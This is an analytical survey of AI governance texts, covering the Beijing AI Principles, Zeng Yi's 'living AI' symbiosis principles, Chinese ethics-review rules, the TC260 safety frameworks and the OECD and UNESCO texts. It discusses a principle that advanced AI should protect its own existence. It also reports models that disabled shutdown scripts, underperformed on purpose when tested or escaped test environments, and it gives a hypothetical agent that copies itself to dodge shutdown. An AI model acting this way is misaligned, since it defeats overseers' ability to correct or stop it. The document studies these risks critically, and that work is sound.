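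The Beijing AI Principles did not rank the individual above the collective either, and "sufficiently" leaves open how much respect is enough. If a city wanted facial recognition cameras on every street, its officials could cite what the principles say about the interests of society to support the plan, and a resident could cite what they say about privacy to oppose it.

The Future of Life Institute's Asilomar list has a similar gap. Under its principle 13, the use of AI on personal data must not "unreasonably" curtail liberty, and a government can argue about what is reasonable. The Asilomar list includes a broader right for people to access, manage and control the data they generate, while the Beijing list includes a duty of informed consent that Asilomar lacks. The two lists are much closer on personal data than is commonly thought.

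The Chinese state's conduct is better evidence for that reading. MERICS found that China's emerging data protection rules restricted companies but left the government almost free to collect citizens' data for policing. It also described AI being used for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling, including of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The Beijing AI Principles could not stop any of this because they gave people under surveillance no one to complain to.

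The drafters may still have been sincere. In his 2020 slides, Zeng criticized the use of facial and emotion recognition on schoolchildren in China, America and the EU, and said this had damaged the relationship between teachers and students. Many Chinese citizens were also concerned about privacy. In a 2019 survey that MERICS cites, more than 70% of respondents were worried about privacy violations from facial recognition.

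### Reception and legal status

According to an excerpt in Finadium's *MIT TR*, *MIT Technology Review* described the principles as "remarkably similar" to Western ones and said they might signal that Beijing was willing to rethink how it used AI. CMS also described them as consistent with what Western companies and governments were promoting. In October, a German data protection journal reprinted the English text as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019).

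The name caused some confusion. A commenter on *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation*, a post on an AI safety forum, pointed out that "Beijing" meant a group of institutes and companies, most of them in the city, not the national government. The user greentfrapp thought the official English translation suggested that the drafters were writing for foreigners, and suspected from the general language that they had put in little effort.

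The most detailed assessment came from TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology. Its writer thought the Beijing principles had more substance than the OECD's, published a few days earlier, partly because they acknowledged the risks of AGI and superintelligence. But the writer found them "hard to take seriously" given China's surveillance of ethnic minorities, and complained that, like most such lists, they lacked concrete steps. The writer also guessed that the science ministry, which backed BAAI, had "very likely" approved publication, which would make the principles a step towards an official position.

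*中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展*, a Chinese survey of the country's AI ethics principles and governance technology, reported that researchers, practitioners and regulators around the world widely accepted the general principles that such lists share, including privacy, transparency and fairness. But it concluded that developers still needed workable technical methods to build these principles into models and products.

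The Beijing AI Principles have no legal force. The drafters called them "an initiative", and the Chinese title, *人工智能北京共识*, means "Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence". They created no auditor, reporting requirement or penalty, so an endorser who ignored them risked only its reputation.

The Beijing AI Principles led to further texts. Zeng later headed work on principles for AI and children, which cover subjects such as privacy, education and children's physical and mental health. He also organised principles on AI for biodiversity and for climate action. He contributed to China's national principles and UNESCO's recommendation as a member of their expert groups.

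### Harmony and "living AI"

Zeng's own views go much further than the 2019 text. In 2018 he led the drafting of the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which, according to MERICS, draw on Chinese philosophers' ideas about harmony and call for humans and machines to live together for mutual benefit. Zeng and colleagues found that the 2018 list touched on eight of the ten topics they tracked but went into little detail. They also argued that AI principles should no longer be purely "human-centered" and should treat both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems".

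The BAAI text contains only traces of that idea. Zeng, Lu and Sun (2023) made it the centre of *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, written for the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, which Zeng directs. They used the terms AGI and superintelligence only for AI that matches or surpasses humans in every aspect of cognition, and wrote that both, unlike today's AI, would be alive.

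Of the 22 principles, 11 apply to AGI and superintelligence, 6 to humans and 5 to everyone. Under the principles, advanced AI systems should have consciousness, emotions and empathy, obey the law, and neither harm people nor stand by while people come to harm. Humans should respect the systems' privacy and avoid discriminating against them. Humans and AI should write the laws of the future society together.

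Two of the principles directly concern loss of control. Under "Existence Protection", AGI and superintelligence need to protect their own existence unless doing so endangers humans or other intelligent beings, or a court has lawfully decided otherwise. Humans should not threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence as groups unless coexistence poses "an extreme existential risk to human existence".

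Many Western safety researchers would consider the first of these principles dangerous. An AI system that protects its own existence has a reason to resist being switched off, which the 2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration asks developers to rule out by design. The exceptions help only if the system accepts a court's decision and judges correctly whether it is a danger to anyone. The second principle sets a very high threshold for people to act, and they might not recognise an extreme risk until it was too late.

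Zeng would probably reply that an AI system without understanding is the greater danger. He and his co-authors argued that conscious systems could make safer decisions, and that superintelligence would probably far exceed humans in empathy and altruism because it would exceed them in every cognitive ability. That inference is doubtful, since a con artist can understand a victim's feelings without caring about them. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) acknowledged this problem in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, writing that an AI system might use its understanding of other minds to deceive people and evade oversight.

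Their solution combines two methods. Automated tools would look for differences between an AI system's values and people's, then explain and correct them, with humans making the final decisions. Developers would also try to give the system self-awareness and empathy, so that it would choose to behave well without supervision. More controversially, humans and superintelligence would shape their shared values together, and human values would have to change too. If AI systems help form the values people judge them by, human decision-makers are a less independent check.

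### Warnings about extinction

On 18 July 2023, six months after the symbiosis principles, Zeng briefed the UN Security Council at its meeting on AI. In his speech, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), he said that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term, a warning that the Beijing AI Principles do not contain. In the short term, people had found no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses. In the long term, nobody had given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and finding some might take decades.

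This is hard to reconcile with his confidence in January that superintelligence would probably be more altruistic than people. The two positions are consistent if developers have to build altruism in and have not yet learned how.

Zeng also told the Council that humans should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons, and that human control of all AI-enabled weapons must be "sufficient, effective and responsible". An operator who has too much information to process, for example, does not have effective control. He proposed a Security Council working group on AI. He spoke as an invited expert, although *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, published the speech the next day.

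His later proposals include the limits that were missing in 2019. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, called the five red lines from the 2024 Beijing dialogue a useful first step but "somewhat ad hoc", even though Zeng had signed them. They worked backwards from how a catastrophe might unfold: something triggers a failure, the AI system starts to harm people, and the harm spreads. They then proposed four red lines to interrupt that sequence:

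- AI must not be able to bypass or mislead human oversight.
- AI must not help anyone to carry out mass surveillance, control or manipulation without consent.
- AI must not change the operating rules of infrastructure, such as power grids, without human authorisation.
- AI must not independently research technologies that pose substantial risks to humanity or have no clear benefit for it.

The second line is not in the dialogue's list, and it protects individuals much more than anything in the Beijing AI Principles. The paper allows exceptions where people consent, either individually or indirectly through democratic processes. Like the dialogue's red lines, the paper's lines need more precise definitions before anyone could enforce them. The paper lists several missing definitions, including what counts as a "critical decision".

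In January 2026 the Communist Party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*, published Peng and Zeng's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence", 2026), a conversation between Zeng and one of the paper's commentators. In July Zeng repeated his warning about extinction at the World Peace Forum in Beijing, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026). He said that nobody would ever build an AI system that was mathematically certain to be safe, so people should keep AI as a tool and never let it decide for them.

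## China's national AI principles and the rules that followed

China's national expert committee published its AI principles in June 2019, and over the next seven years Chinese ministries turned many of the committee's ideas into compulsory procedures. Official warnings about AI escaping human control also grew, from one cautious sentence in 2019 to a speech by President Xi Jinping in 2026. But the compulsory rules mostly address other harms, and the documents that discuss loss of control in detail are not binding.

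### The eight principles of 2019

*Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019), a translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project, has eight headings: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance.

Much of the list would fit in any country's AI principles. AI should serve the common well-being of humanity, developers should remove bias from data and algorithms, and people should receive notice of possible risks. Other parts reflect China's priorities more clearly. Under the first principle, AI development should rest on "safeguarding societal security and respecting human rights", with security listed first. The third is partly industrial policy, under which AI should modernise every trade, narrow the gaps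 between regions and save resources, and nobody should monopolise data or platforms. The seventh calls for an international consensus on AI governance, but "with full respect for each country's principles and practices", which would let a government join and still reject any rule it disliked.

The fifth and eighth principles matter most for advanced AI. Under the fifth, AI systems should become steadily more transparent, reliable and controllable, and "gradually" become auditable and traceable. The committee set no deadline or minimum standard, so a developer could comply with a system nobody can audit as long as its next one was slightly better. Under the eighth, policymakers should respect the "natural laws of AI development" and promote innovation while looking for risks that might arise, including those from more advanced AI. The committee did not explain what policymakers should do when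 innovation and caution conflict.

### The Ethical Norms of 2021

On 25 September 2021 the same committee published a longer text, *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies), to put the principles into practice. Its 25 articles apply to anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, including officials, companies and ordinary consumers.

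The six basic norms are to improve human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen accountability, and improve people's understanding of ethics. Under the first, everyone should give priority to the public interest. This comes close to ranking the collective above the individual, which the Beijing AI Principles had avoided, although the national committee also called for respect for human rights.

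The fourth norm in the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) includes the clause "Ensure that AI is always under human control," as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. AGORA's version has "meaningful human control" instead, which is a higher standard, since an operator with too much to process is only formally in control. *Ethical Norms* also gives people the right to refuse an AI service, to stop interacting with it and to terminate the system's operation at any time.

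The other 18 norms give each group its own duties:

- Managers, including government officials, should define the limits of their own power, respect people's privacy and freedom, and set up monitoring and early warning of risks.
- Researchers should examine their own work, refuse projects that violate ethics, improve data quality and strengthen ethics review to avoid bias.
- Suppliers should tell customers when a product uses AI, give them a simple way to turn it off, prepare for emergencies and compensation, and be ready to help when someone has to intervene in a system lawfully.
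- Users should check that a system suits the task, avoid misusing it, report safety flaws and learn how to respond in an emergency.

CSET's editors noted that the document does not specify how to enforce these norms and mentions no punishment for breaking them. Managers have a duty to protect privacy, but the committee gave citizens nowhere to complain if an official violates it. The committee did invite government departments, companies and universities to write more specific rules.

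### Compulsory ethics review

China made AI ethics requirements compulsory through its general system for regulating science. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, traces this process to official opinions on science ethics in 2022. The next year, ten bodies, including a committee of the Central Military Commission, issued detailed rules. Under the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), in force since 1 December 2023, any university, institute, hospital or company that works on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation.

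The ministries then published a draft of separate measures for AI in August 2025, and ten departments adopted the final text on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026). They released it on 3 April, and it took effect immediately. The measures are binding on the organisations they cover, although *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, calls them a "trial guideline". "Trial" here means that ministries may revise the measures.

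A committee must judge each project on six criteria: human well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, transparency, accountability, and privacy. Five of these match the basic norms of 2021, so most of those norms became criteria that can stop a project. The sixth, transparency, replaces ethical education.

The human control clause is somewhat weaker in the 2026 measures than in the 2021 text. The 2021 text gave people the right to shut a system down at any time and required AI to be under human control "always". The 2026 measures require reviewers to check whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in the basic operation" of a system, and whether there are plans for monitoring and emergencies. A system could pass that review even if its users could not shut it down completely.

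Suppose a company in Hangzhou is developing a system that sets drug doses in intensive care without asking a doctor. The review would go as follows:

1. The project's leader writes a risk assessment and an emergency plan, then applies to the company's ethics committee. A company without a committee uses a service centre, an outside body that carries out reviews for others.
2. At least five committee members meet. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it, and approval takes two-thirds of those present.
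3. The ministries keep a list of projects that need a second review, and highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting health or safety are on it. The company therefore applies to the provincial authorities, who convene at least five outside experts. These experts normally report within another 30 days, and the committee makes its final decision on the basis of their opinion.
4. The company registers the approved project on a national platform within 30 days and reports on it every year by 31 March.
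5. The committee reviews the project again, normally at least every six months, and can suspend or end it.

Of the list's other two entries, one covers systems that join people to machines and strongly affect their behaviour, emotions or health, and the other covers algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise society. All three entries come almost unchanged from the 2023 rules.

Suppose the same company trained a model to design its own successors. The project would probably need an ordinary review, because it could endanger public order or life. But the list in the April text has no entry for self-improvement, self-replication or knowledge of weapons, though the ministries can add entries at any time. Unless officials read the entry on autonomous decisions broadly enough to cover the project, only the company's own committee would examine it.

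The newsletter Geopolitechs compares the system to the way governments regulate medicines. The comparison is too generous for most projects, because AI developers can approve those themselves, while a drug company can't approve its own drug. The article on committees refers back to the 2023 rules, which require one only for sensitive research, although Geopolitechs reads the measures as requiring every AI developer to have one.

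### Algorithms, generative AI and the Cybersecurity Law

Rules on consumer services applied to companies sooner. China's 2022 rules cover recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which video or news story a person sees next. The law firm Zhong Lun notes that article 7 requires providers to have systems for ethics review. The generative AI measures of 2023 require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Under both sets of rules, a provider whose service could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). According to Geopolitechs, companies must now include proof of ethics review in that filing.

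Failing to complete the filing can hurt a chatbot company much more than a fine would, because it delays or prevents a lawful launch. But the generative AI measures don't apply to models not offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a laboratory's most dangerous model if it were kept for internal use. The 2026 ethics measures partly fill this gap, since they cover research. They also let a project skip the second, expert review if a filing or licensing system already checks its ethics.

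China's legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) reports that members of the legislature's Standing Committee, local governments and members of the public had asked for a response to AI's rapid growth. The new article 20, as quoted in Chambers' *Key Points of China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments*, states that China supports AI research, algorithms and computing infrastructure, "improves ethical norms", and "strengthens risk monitoring, assessment, and security supervision". These provisions describe only what the state does, so a company can't breach the article.

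The amendment also raised the fines for breaking the law's existing security duties (Library of Congress, *China*, 2026). The maximum is now 10 million yuan, or roughly $1.4 million, according to Mondaq's *Revisions to Cybersecurity Law Completed*.

| Text | Who must act | Main duty | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical Norms, 2021 | Everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI | Follow the norms | None stated |
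| Algorithm rules, 2022 | Providers of recommendation algorithms | Ethics review system; filing if the service can sway opinion | Warning, then a fine of up to 100,000 yuan |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Providers of services to the mainland public | Content rules; assessment and filing if the service can sway opinion | Penalties under other laws; suspension of the service |
| Science ethics measures, 2023 | Organisations doing research that raises ethical risks | Review before starting; outside experts for listed projects | Penalties under other laws; civil or criminal liability |
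| AI ethics measures, 2026 | Organisations doing AI research that raises ethical risks | The same, with six criteria for AI | Penalties under four named laws and others |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended from 2026 | Network operators and others with security duties | Existing security duties | Fines of up to 10 million yuan |

These texts leave it unclear what penalty a laboratory would face for skipping an ethics review. The AI ethics measures refer to "corresponding penalties" under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. Those laws punish failures such as poor network security or misuse of personal data. A laboratory that trained a dangerous model on a secure network with lawfully collected data might not have violated any of them, though officials could still stop the project.

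Victims can also sue. The Supreme People's Court issued an opinion, summarised in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026), that makes liability for generative AI software depend on fault, so a victim has to show more than harm. According to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care on developers and providers. A company that had skipped a compulsory review would presumably find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

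### The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025

Catastrophic risk appears mainly in a different series of documents. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The framework divides risks into two classes. Inherent risks, such as opaque models, poisoned data and insecure chips, come from the technology itself. Application risks come from its use, and the framework sorts them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks.

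The document lists weapons among the real-world risks and warns that AI could greatly reduce "the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, make and use missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It asks developers to exclude sensitive data about such weapons from training and calls for better tracing of how customers use AI systems.

Loss of control is the last item under ethical risks, just after changing views of employment, fertility and education. The text says a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The remedies listed for ethical risks are filtering out discrimination and putting emergency controls on AI in government, infrastructure and other key sectors. Neither would do much about a system that had copied itself elsewhere. A more relevant proposal, later in the text, is to register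 AI systems above some threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, for which no figure is given. The scientists at the Beijing dialogue had asked for much the same thing six months earlier, although that doesn't prove they influenced TC260.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It added a third class of risk, derivative risks, which covers wider effects on society such as lost jobs and electricity demand, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), a summary for European standards bodies. It also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. A system's level depends on where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used.

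The framework's passage on weapons became more specific. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily article (Jiang, 2025), quotes its warning that extremists could use AI to learn how to build nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, "undermining existing control regimes". The drafters acknowledged that broad training data may contain the basics of these weapons, and that some AI systems can also retrieve outside documents. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that models absorb dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and military uses, during training. One proposed remedy was again to exclude sensitive data from training, but a model that can retrieve documents could still look up the excluded information.

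Version 2.0 also gives more prominence to loss of control. It adds a fifth governance principle, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. It says that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. An appendix calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, version 2.0 suggests circuit breakers, which cut a system off when something goes wrong, and "one-click control", which lets an operator intervene with a single action.

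Such switches are cheap and would stop many accidents. But they work only if the AI system doesn't interfere with them, or if engineers put them out of its reach.

The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, is as unsettled as the English one. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. The glossary distinguishes between a machine ceasing to follow rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. Version 2.0 also uses the term for the spread of dangerous weapons knowledge beyond anyone's control.

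The framework is not binding, and nobody can be fined for ignoring it. The CAC described version 2.0 as a "technical document" of the standards committee in its announcement, which Geopolitechs translates in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework's influence comes through later standards. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards four months after version 1.0, and that some standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks.

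### Version 3.0 and Xi's speech

In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements compiled by an American institute that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence. He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control", adopting as his own policy a clause that an expert committee had written in 2021.

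TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports. Its principle on loss of control repeats Xi's sentence almost word for word. In a larger change, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now describes uncontrolled behaviour as something that has already happened. It cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, and broke out of test environments into real systems outside them.

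These cases appear in the first class of risks, those inherent to models, alongside false outputs and weak safeguards. Version 1.0 treated loss of control as a distant ethical concern. The risk in the new passage does not depend on self-awareness, since a model may disable its off switch simply to finish its task. That makes it a much more practical problem for engineers than a machine that becomes self-aware and seeks power. A model that can disable its off switch also shows the limits of one-click control.

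In the preface, the drafters wrote that AI was already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction exceed what humans can predict and control. They also called for research into common rules on catastrophic risks.

Regulators had already begun to write more specific guidance for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In May, the CAC and other agencies asked developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and said users should keep the final decision, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Chinese standards also allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but The Straits Times found no Chinese proposal for independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

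### How the wording on long-term risk changed

| Text | Words on advanced AI | When the danger arises | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance Principles, 2019 | "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" | Future | Research and anticipate |
| Ethical Norms, 2021 | "Ensure that AI is always under human control" | Not stated | People may stop a system at any time |
| Framework 1.0, 2024 | "attempting to seize control from humans" | Future | Emergency controls in key sectors; registration above a threshold |
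| Framework 2.0, 2025 | "vying with humanity for control" | Future, perhaps suddenly | Circuit breakers; one-click control; human final decision |
| Framework 3.0, 2026 | 拒绝用户指令 (refusing users' instructions); 灾难性风险 (catastrophic risks) | Early cases already reported | Laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response; research on common rules |

In 2021 the committee strengthened the wording on control but dropped the 2019 sentence about increasingly advanced AI. It asked managers to study "potential risks" in general, and told everyone not to "underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks". Like the 2019 text, the 2021 norms do not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction. A reader at the time could reasonably have concluded that the committee was thinking of existing uses of AI, such as factory robots and loan algorithms.

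The documents from 2024 on can't be read as being about factory robots, because they mention AI that copies itself and seeks power. By 2026 the drafters wanted prompt action against risks to national security, the public interest and "human survival and development" (人类生存发展), all listed in the same sentence.

### Catastrophic risk, growth and political control

Some observers conclude that the Chinese state now takes catastrophic risk seriously. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks "into policy considerations", according to Sheehan and Singer. The attention also seems to be more than diplomacy, since Sheehan and Singer judged that version 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. They based this partly on the CAC's decision to release it at a domestic event instead of at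 the United Nations a week later. Alibaba and Huawei are among the acknowledged contributors, which suggests that companies expect the document to have some influence.

MIRI's collection is weaker evidence for this view than it seems, because its compilers chose statements that showed willingness to cooperate. Readers can't learn from it how often officials said the opposite. *Global Times*, the state newspaper that published Zeng's speech on extinction in 2023, has since attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

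Others think that development and political control still come first, and the legal texts mostly support this view. Version 3.0 makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same passage that raises catastrophic risk. It also lists foreign export controls on chips among the safety risks of AI, although the usual complaint about those controls is that they slow China down. Sheehan and Singer found that control of politically sensitive content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and that Beijing weighed development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". The summary of the draft ethics measures in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes reviewers as protecting both human lives and "the Communist Party-led social order". *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*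 (Chen, 2026) reports that data leaks and hallucinations were among the concerns when the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026.

A wish for political control can give a government reason to worry about advanced AI because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the party's. A government that censors chatbots also has regulators, filing systems and technical staff that it could use to regulate more dangerous models. The aims of political control and safety diverge when safety would require a developer to slow down. None of China's binding rules sets a capability level at which a developer must stop training. The detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control come from a voluntary framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency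 Preparedness in China* (2025) describes this framework alongside pledges by Chinese companies.

Chinese lawmaking can take time, which might be the only reason there is no binding rule. The norms of 2021 took almost five years to become review criteria for AI, and loss of control entered the framework only in 2024. But the authorities can move quickly on a subject they consider urgent. Standards on labelling AI-generated content took effect within about a year of version 1.0. Labels are far easier to specify than a test for whether a model would resist shutdown, which explains some of the difference in speed but probably not all of it.

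China still had no general AI law when lawmakers amended the Cybersecurity Law, according to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025). In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. Such a law would be a natural place for a registration threshold like the one TC260 proposed in 2024, and including one would be much stronger evidence of concern about catastrophe than another speech.

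## The OECD principles and the UNESCO recommendation

The OECD and UNESCO have both published AI principles for many governments. The OECD's came out in May 2019, and UNESCO's much longer text followed in November 2021. Neither text is binding, and neither mentions AGI, superintelligence or human extinction. But since 2024 the OECD text has included a clause on shutting down AI systems that behave in undesired ways, and the UNESCO text rules out two uses of AI.

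### The OECD's five principles and five recommendations

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first standard on AI agreed between governments. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to help prepare it, and ministers then adopted it.

The first half contains five principles, mainly for "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in building or running an AI system. In their present form they are:

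1. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
2. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy, and should keep a capacity for human oversight.
3. They should tell people when they are dealing with AI, and give anyone harmed by an AI system's output enough information to challenge it.
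4. AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives, under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use.
5. AI actors should answer for how their systems work, keep decisions traceable and manage risks at every stage.

Several of these duties are conditional. Suppose a bank refuses a loan based on a model that its own engineers can't explain. Under the third principle, the bank should describe the factors behind the decision only "where feasible and useful", and it could reply that this isn't feasible. It should still give the applicant enough information to challenge the refusal, because that duty has no such exception. Unless a national law sets the standard, the bank decides how much information is enough.

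The second half contains five recommendations to governments, mostly about growth. Governments should invest in research, build up data and computing infrastructure, and help AI move from the laboratory into use. They should also train workers, support those who lose their jobs, and cooperate with one another on technical standards and measurement. The third recommendation includes reviewing regulations "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI", which is close to the Chinese committee's principle on agile governance. The five recommendations do not include licensing developers or stopping projects.

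### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 the OECD rewrote its definition of an AI system to clearly cover generative AI and allow for systems that keep changing after release. This definition may have had more influence than the principles, because drafters elsewhere copied it into binding texts, including the EU's AI Act.

Ministers revised the OECD principles on 3 May 2024. They added references to misinformation, misuse (deliberate or not), environmental sustainability and cooperation with suppliers. They also expanded some headings for clarity. The heading of the second principle, previously "Human-centred values and fairness", now includes the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.

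The addition that matters most for advanced AI is in the fourth principle, which states that there should be mechanisms for people to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour".

A company might tell an AI agent to cut its computing bill, and the agent might start copying itself onto servers it has rented elsewhere. To override the agent, staff would have to stop the copying. They might repair it by retraining it or taking away its access to payment systems. To decommission it, they would have to shut down every copy, including those on the rented servers. An off switch that the agent could disable or survive would not meet the standard, because the clause requires that people actually be able to do these things.

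That makes the clause stronger than it looks. But the phrase "as appropriate" weakens it, and it doesn't name anyone who must build or test the mechanisms. It also applies only to systems that already exist, so a developer doesn't have to show, before training a more capable model, that it will be able to shut that model down.

### Adherents, and the G20 version that China accepted

Forty-two countries signed up to the OECD principles at the start, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A review by the OECD (2024) lists 46 as of December 2023: the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The OECD's website now lists 47, which is consistent with Saudi Arabia joining in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025)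 put the number of non-members at ten, but a total of 47 would include only nine.

Governments have a small practical reason to adhere to the Recommendation. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that merged its work with the OECD's in 2024, accepts new members only if they adhere and pay €20,000 a year, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Saudi Arabia joined the partnership eight months after adhering.

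China is not on the 2023 list of adherents, and the later total does not appear to include it. But it accepted much the same ideas through the G20, whose members also include Russia and Saudi Arabia. In June 2019, the same month that China's expert committee published its own principles, G20 leaders met in Osaka and welcomed a set of "G20 AI Principles" drawn from the OECD's.

It is therefore hard for the Chinese government to dismiss the OECD principles as a Western invention, or for Western governments to claim that China rejected them. But China committed to less by accepting the G20 version than it would have by adhering to the OECD recommendation, because the OECD expects adherents to "do their best" to implement a recommendation. The clause on overriding and decommissioning AI systems was also added five years after China's leaders welcomed the G20 version in 2019.

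### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) has 141 numbered paragraphs, in three main layers:

- Four values: human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies.
- Ten principles: proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness; sustainability; privacy; human oversight; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; public awareness; and adaptive governance that involves many groups.
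- Eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment; governance; data; development and international cooperation; the environment; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; the economy and labour; and health.

The UNESCO recommendation differs most from the OECD text in its policy areas. It says governments should set aside public money for gender equality in technology and check whether automated translation is wearing away local dialects. It also says that nobody should use AI applications that do disproportionate damage to the environment, and that governments should never give AI systems legal personality, so that a person or organisation always remains responsible. Yi Zeng's symbiosis principles of 2023 take nearly the opposite position on legal personality.

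UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the recommendation on 23 November 2021, according to AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021). They included China but not the United States, which had left the agency and did not rejoin until 2023.

In July 2025 the State Department announced that the United States will withdraw from UNESCO on 31 December 2026. The country remains a full member until then, as South Asian Herald's *United States to Withdraw from UNESCO by End of 2026* explains. This will be the third American exit, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The U.S. Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the Third Time*. The department objected to "divisive social and cultural causes", the admission of Palestine, and too much focus on the UN's development goals, but made no complaint about AI.

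The US withdrawal from UNESCO has little legal effect, since the Recommendation is voluntary even for members. But from January the United States, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are based, will have no vote on revisions to it. The United States is still a member of the OECD, so it will formally support only the OECD's text.

### Surveillance, social scoring and decisions about life and death

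UNESCO sets out its red lines in a single sentence at the end of the principle on proportionality: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring usually means rating people on their general conduct and then granting or refusing them benefits. Neither the OECD principles nor China's 2019 principles contain a comparable prohibition.

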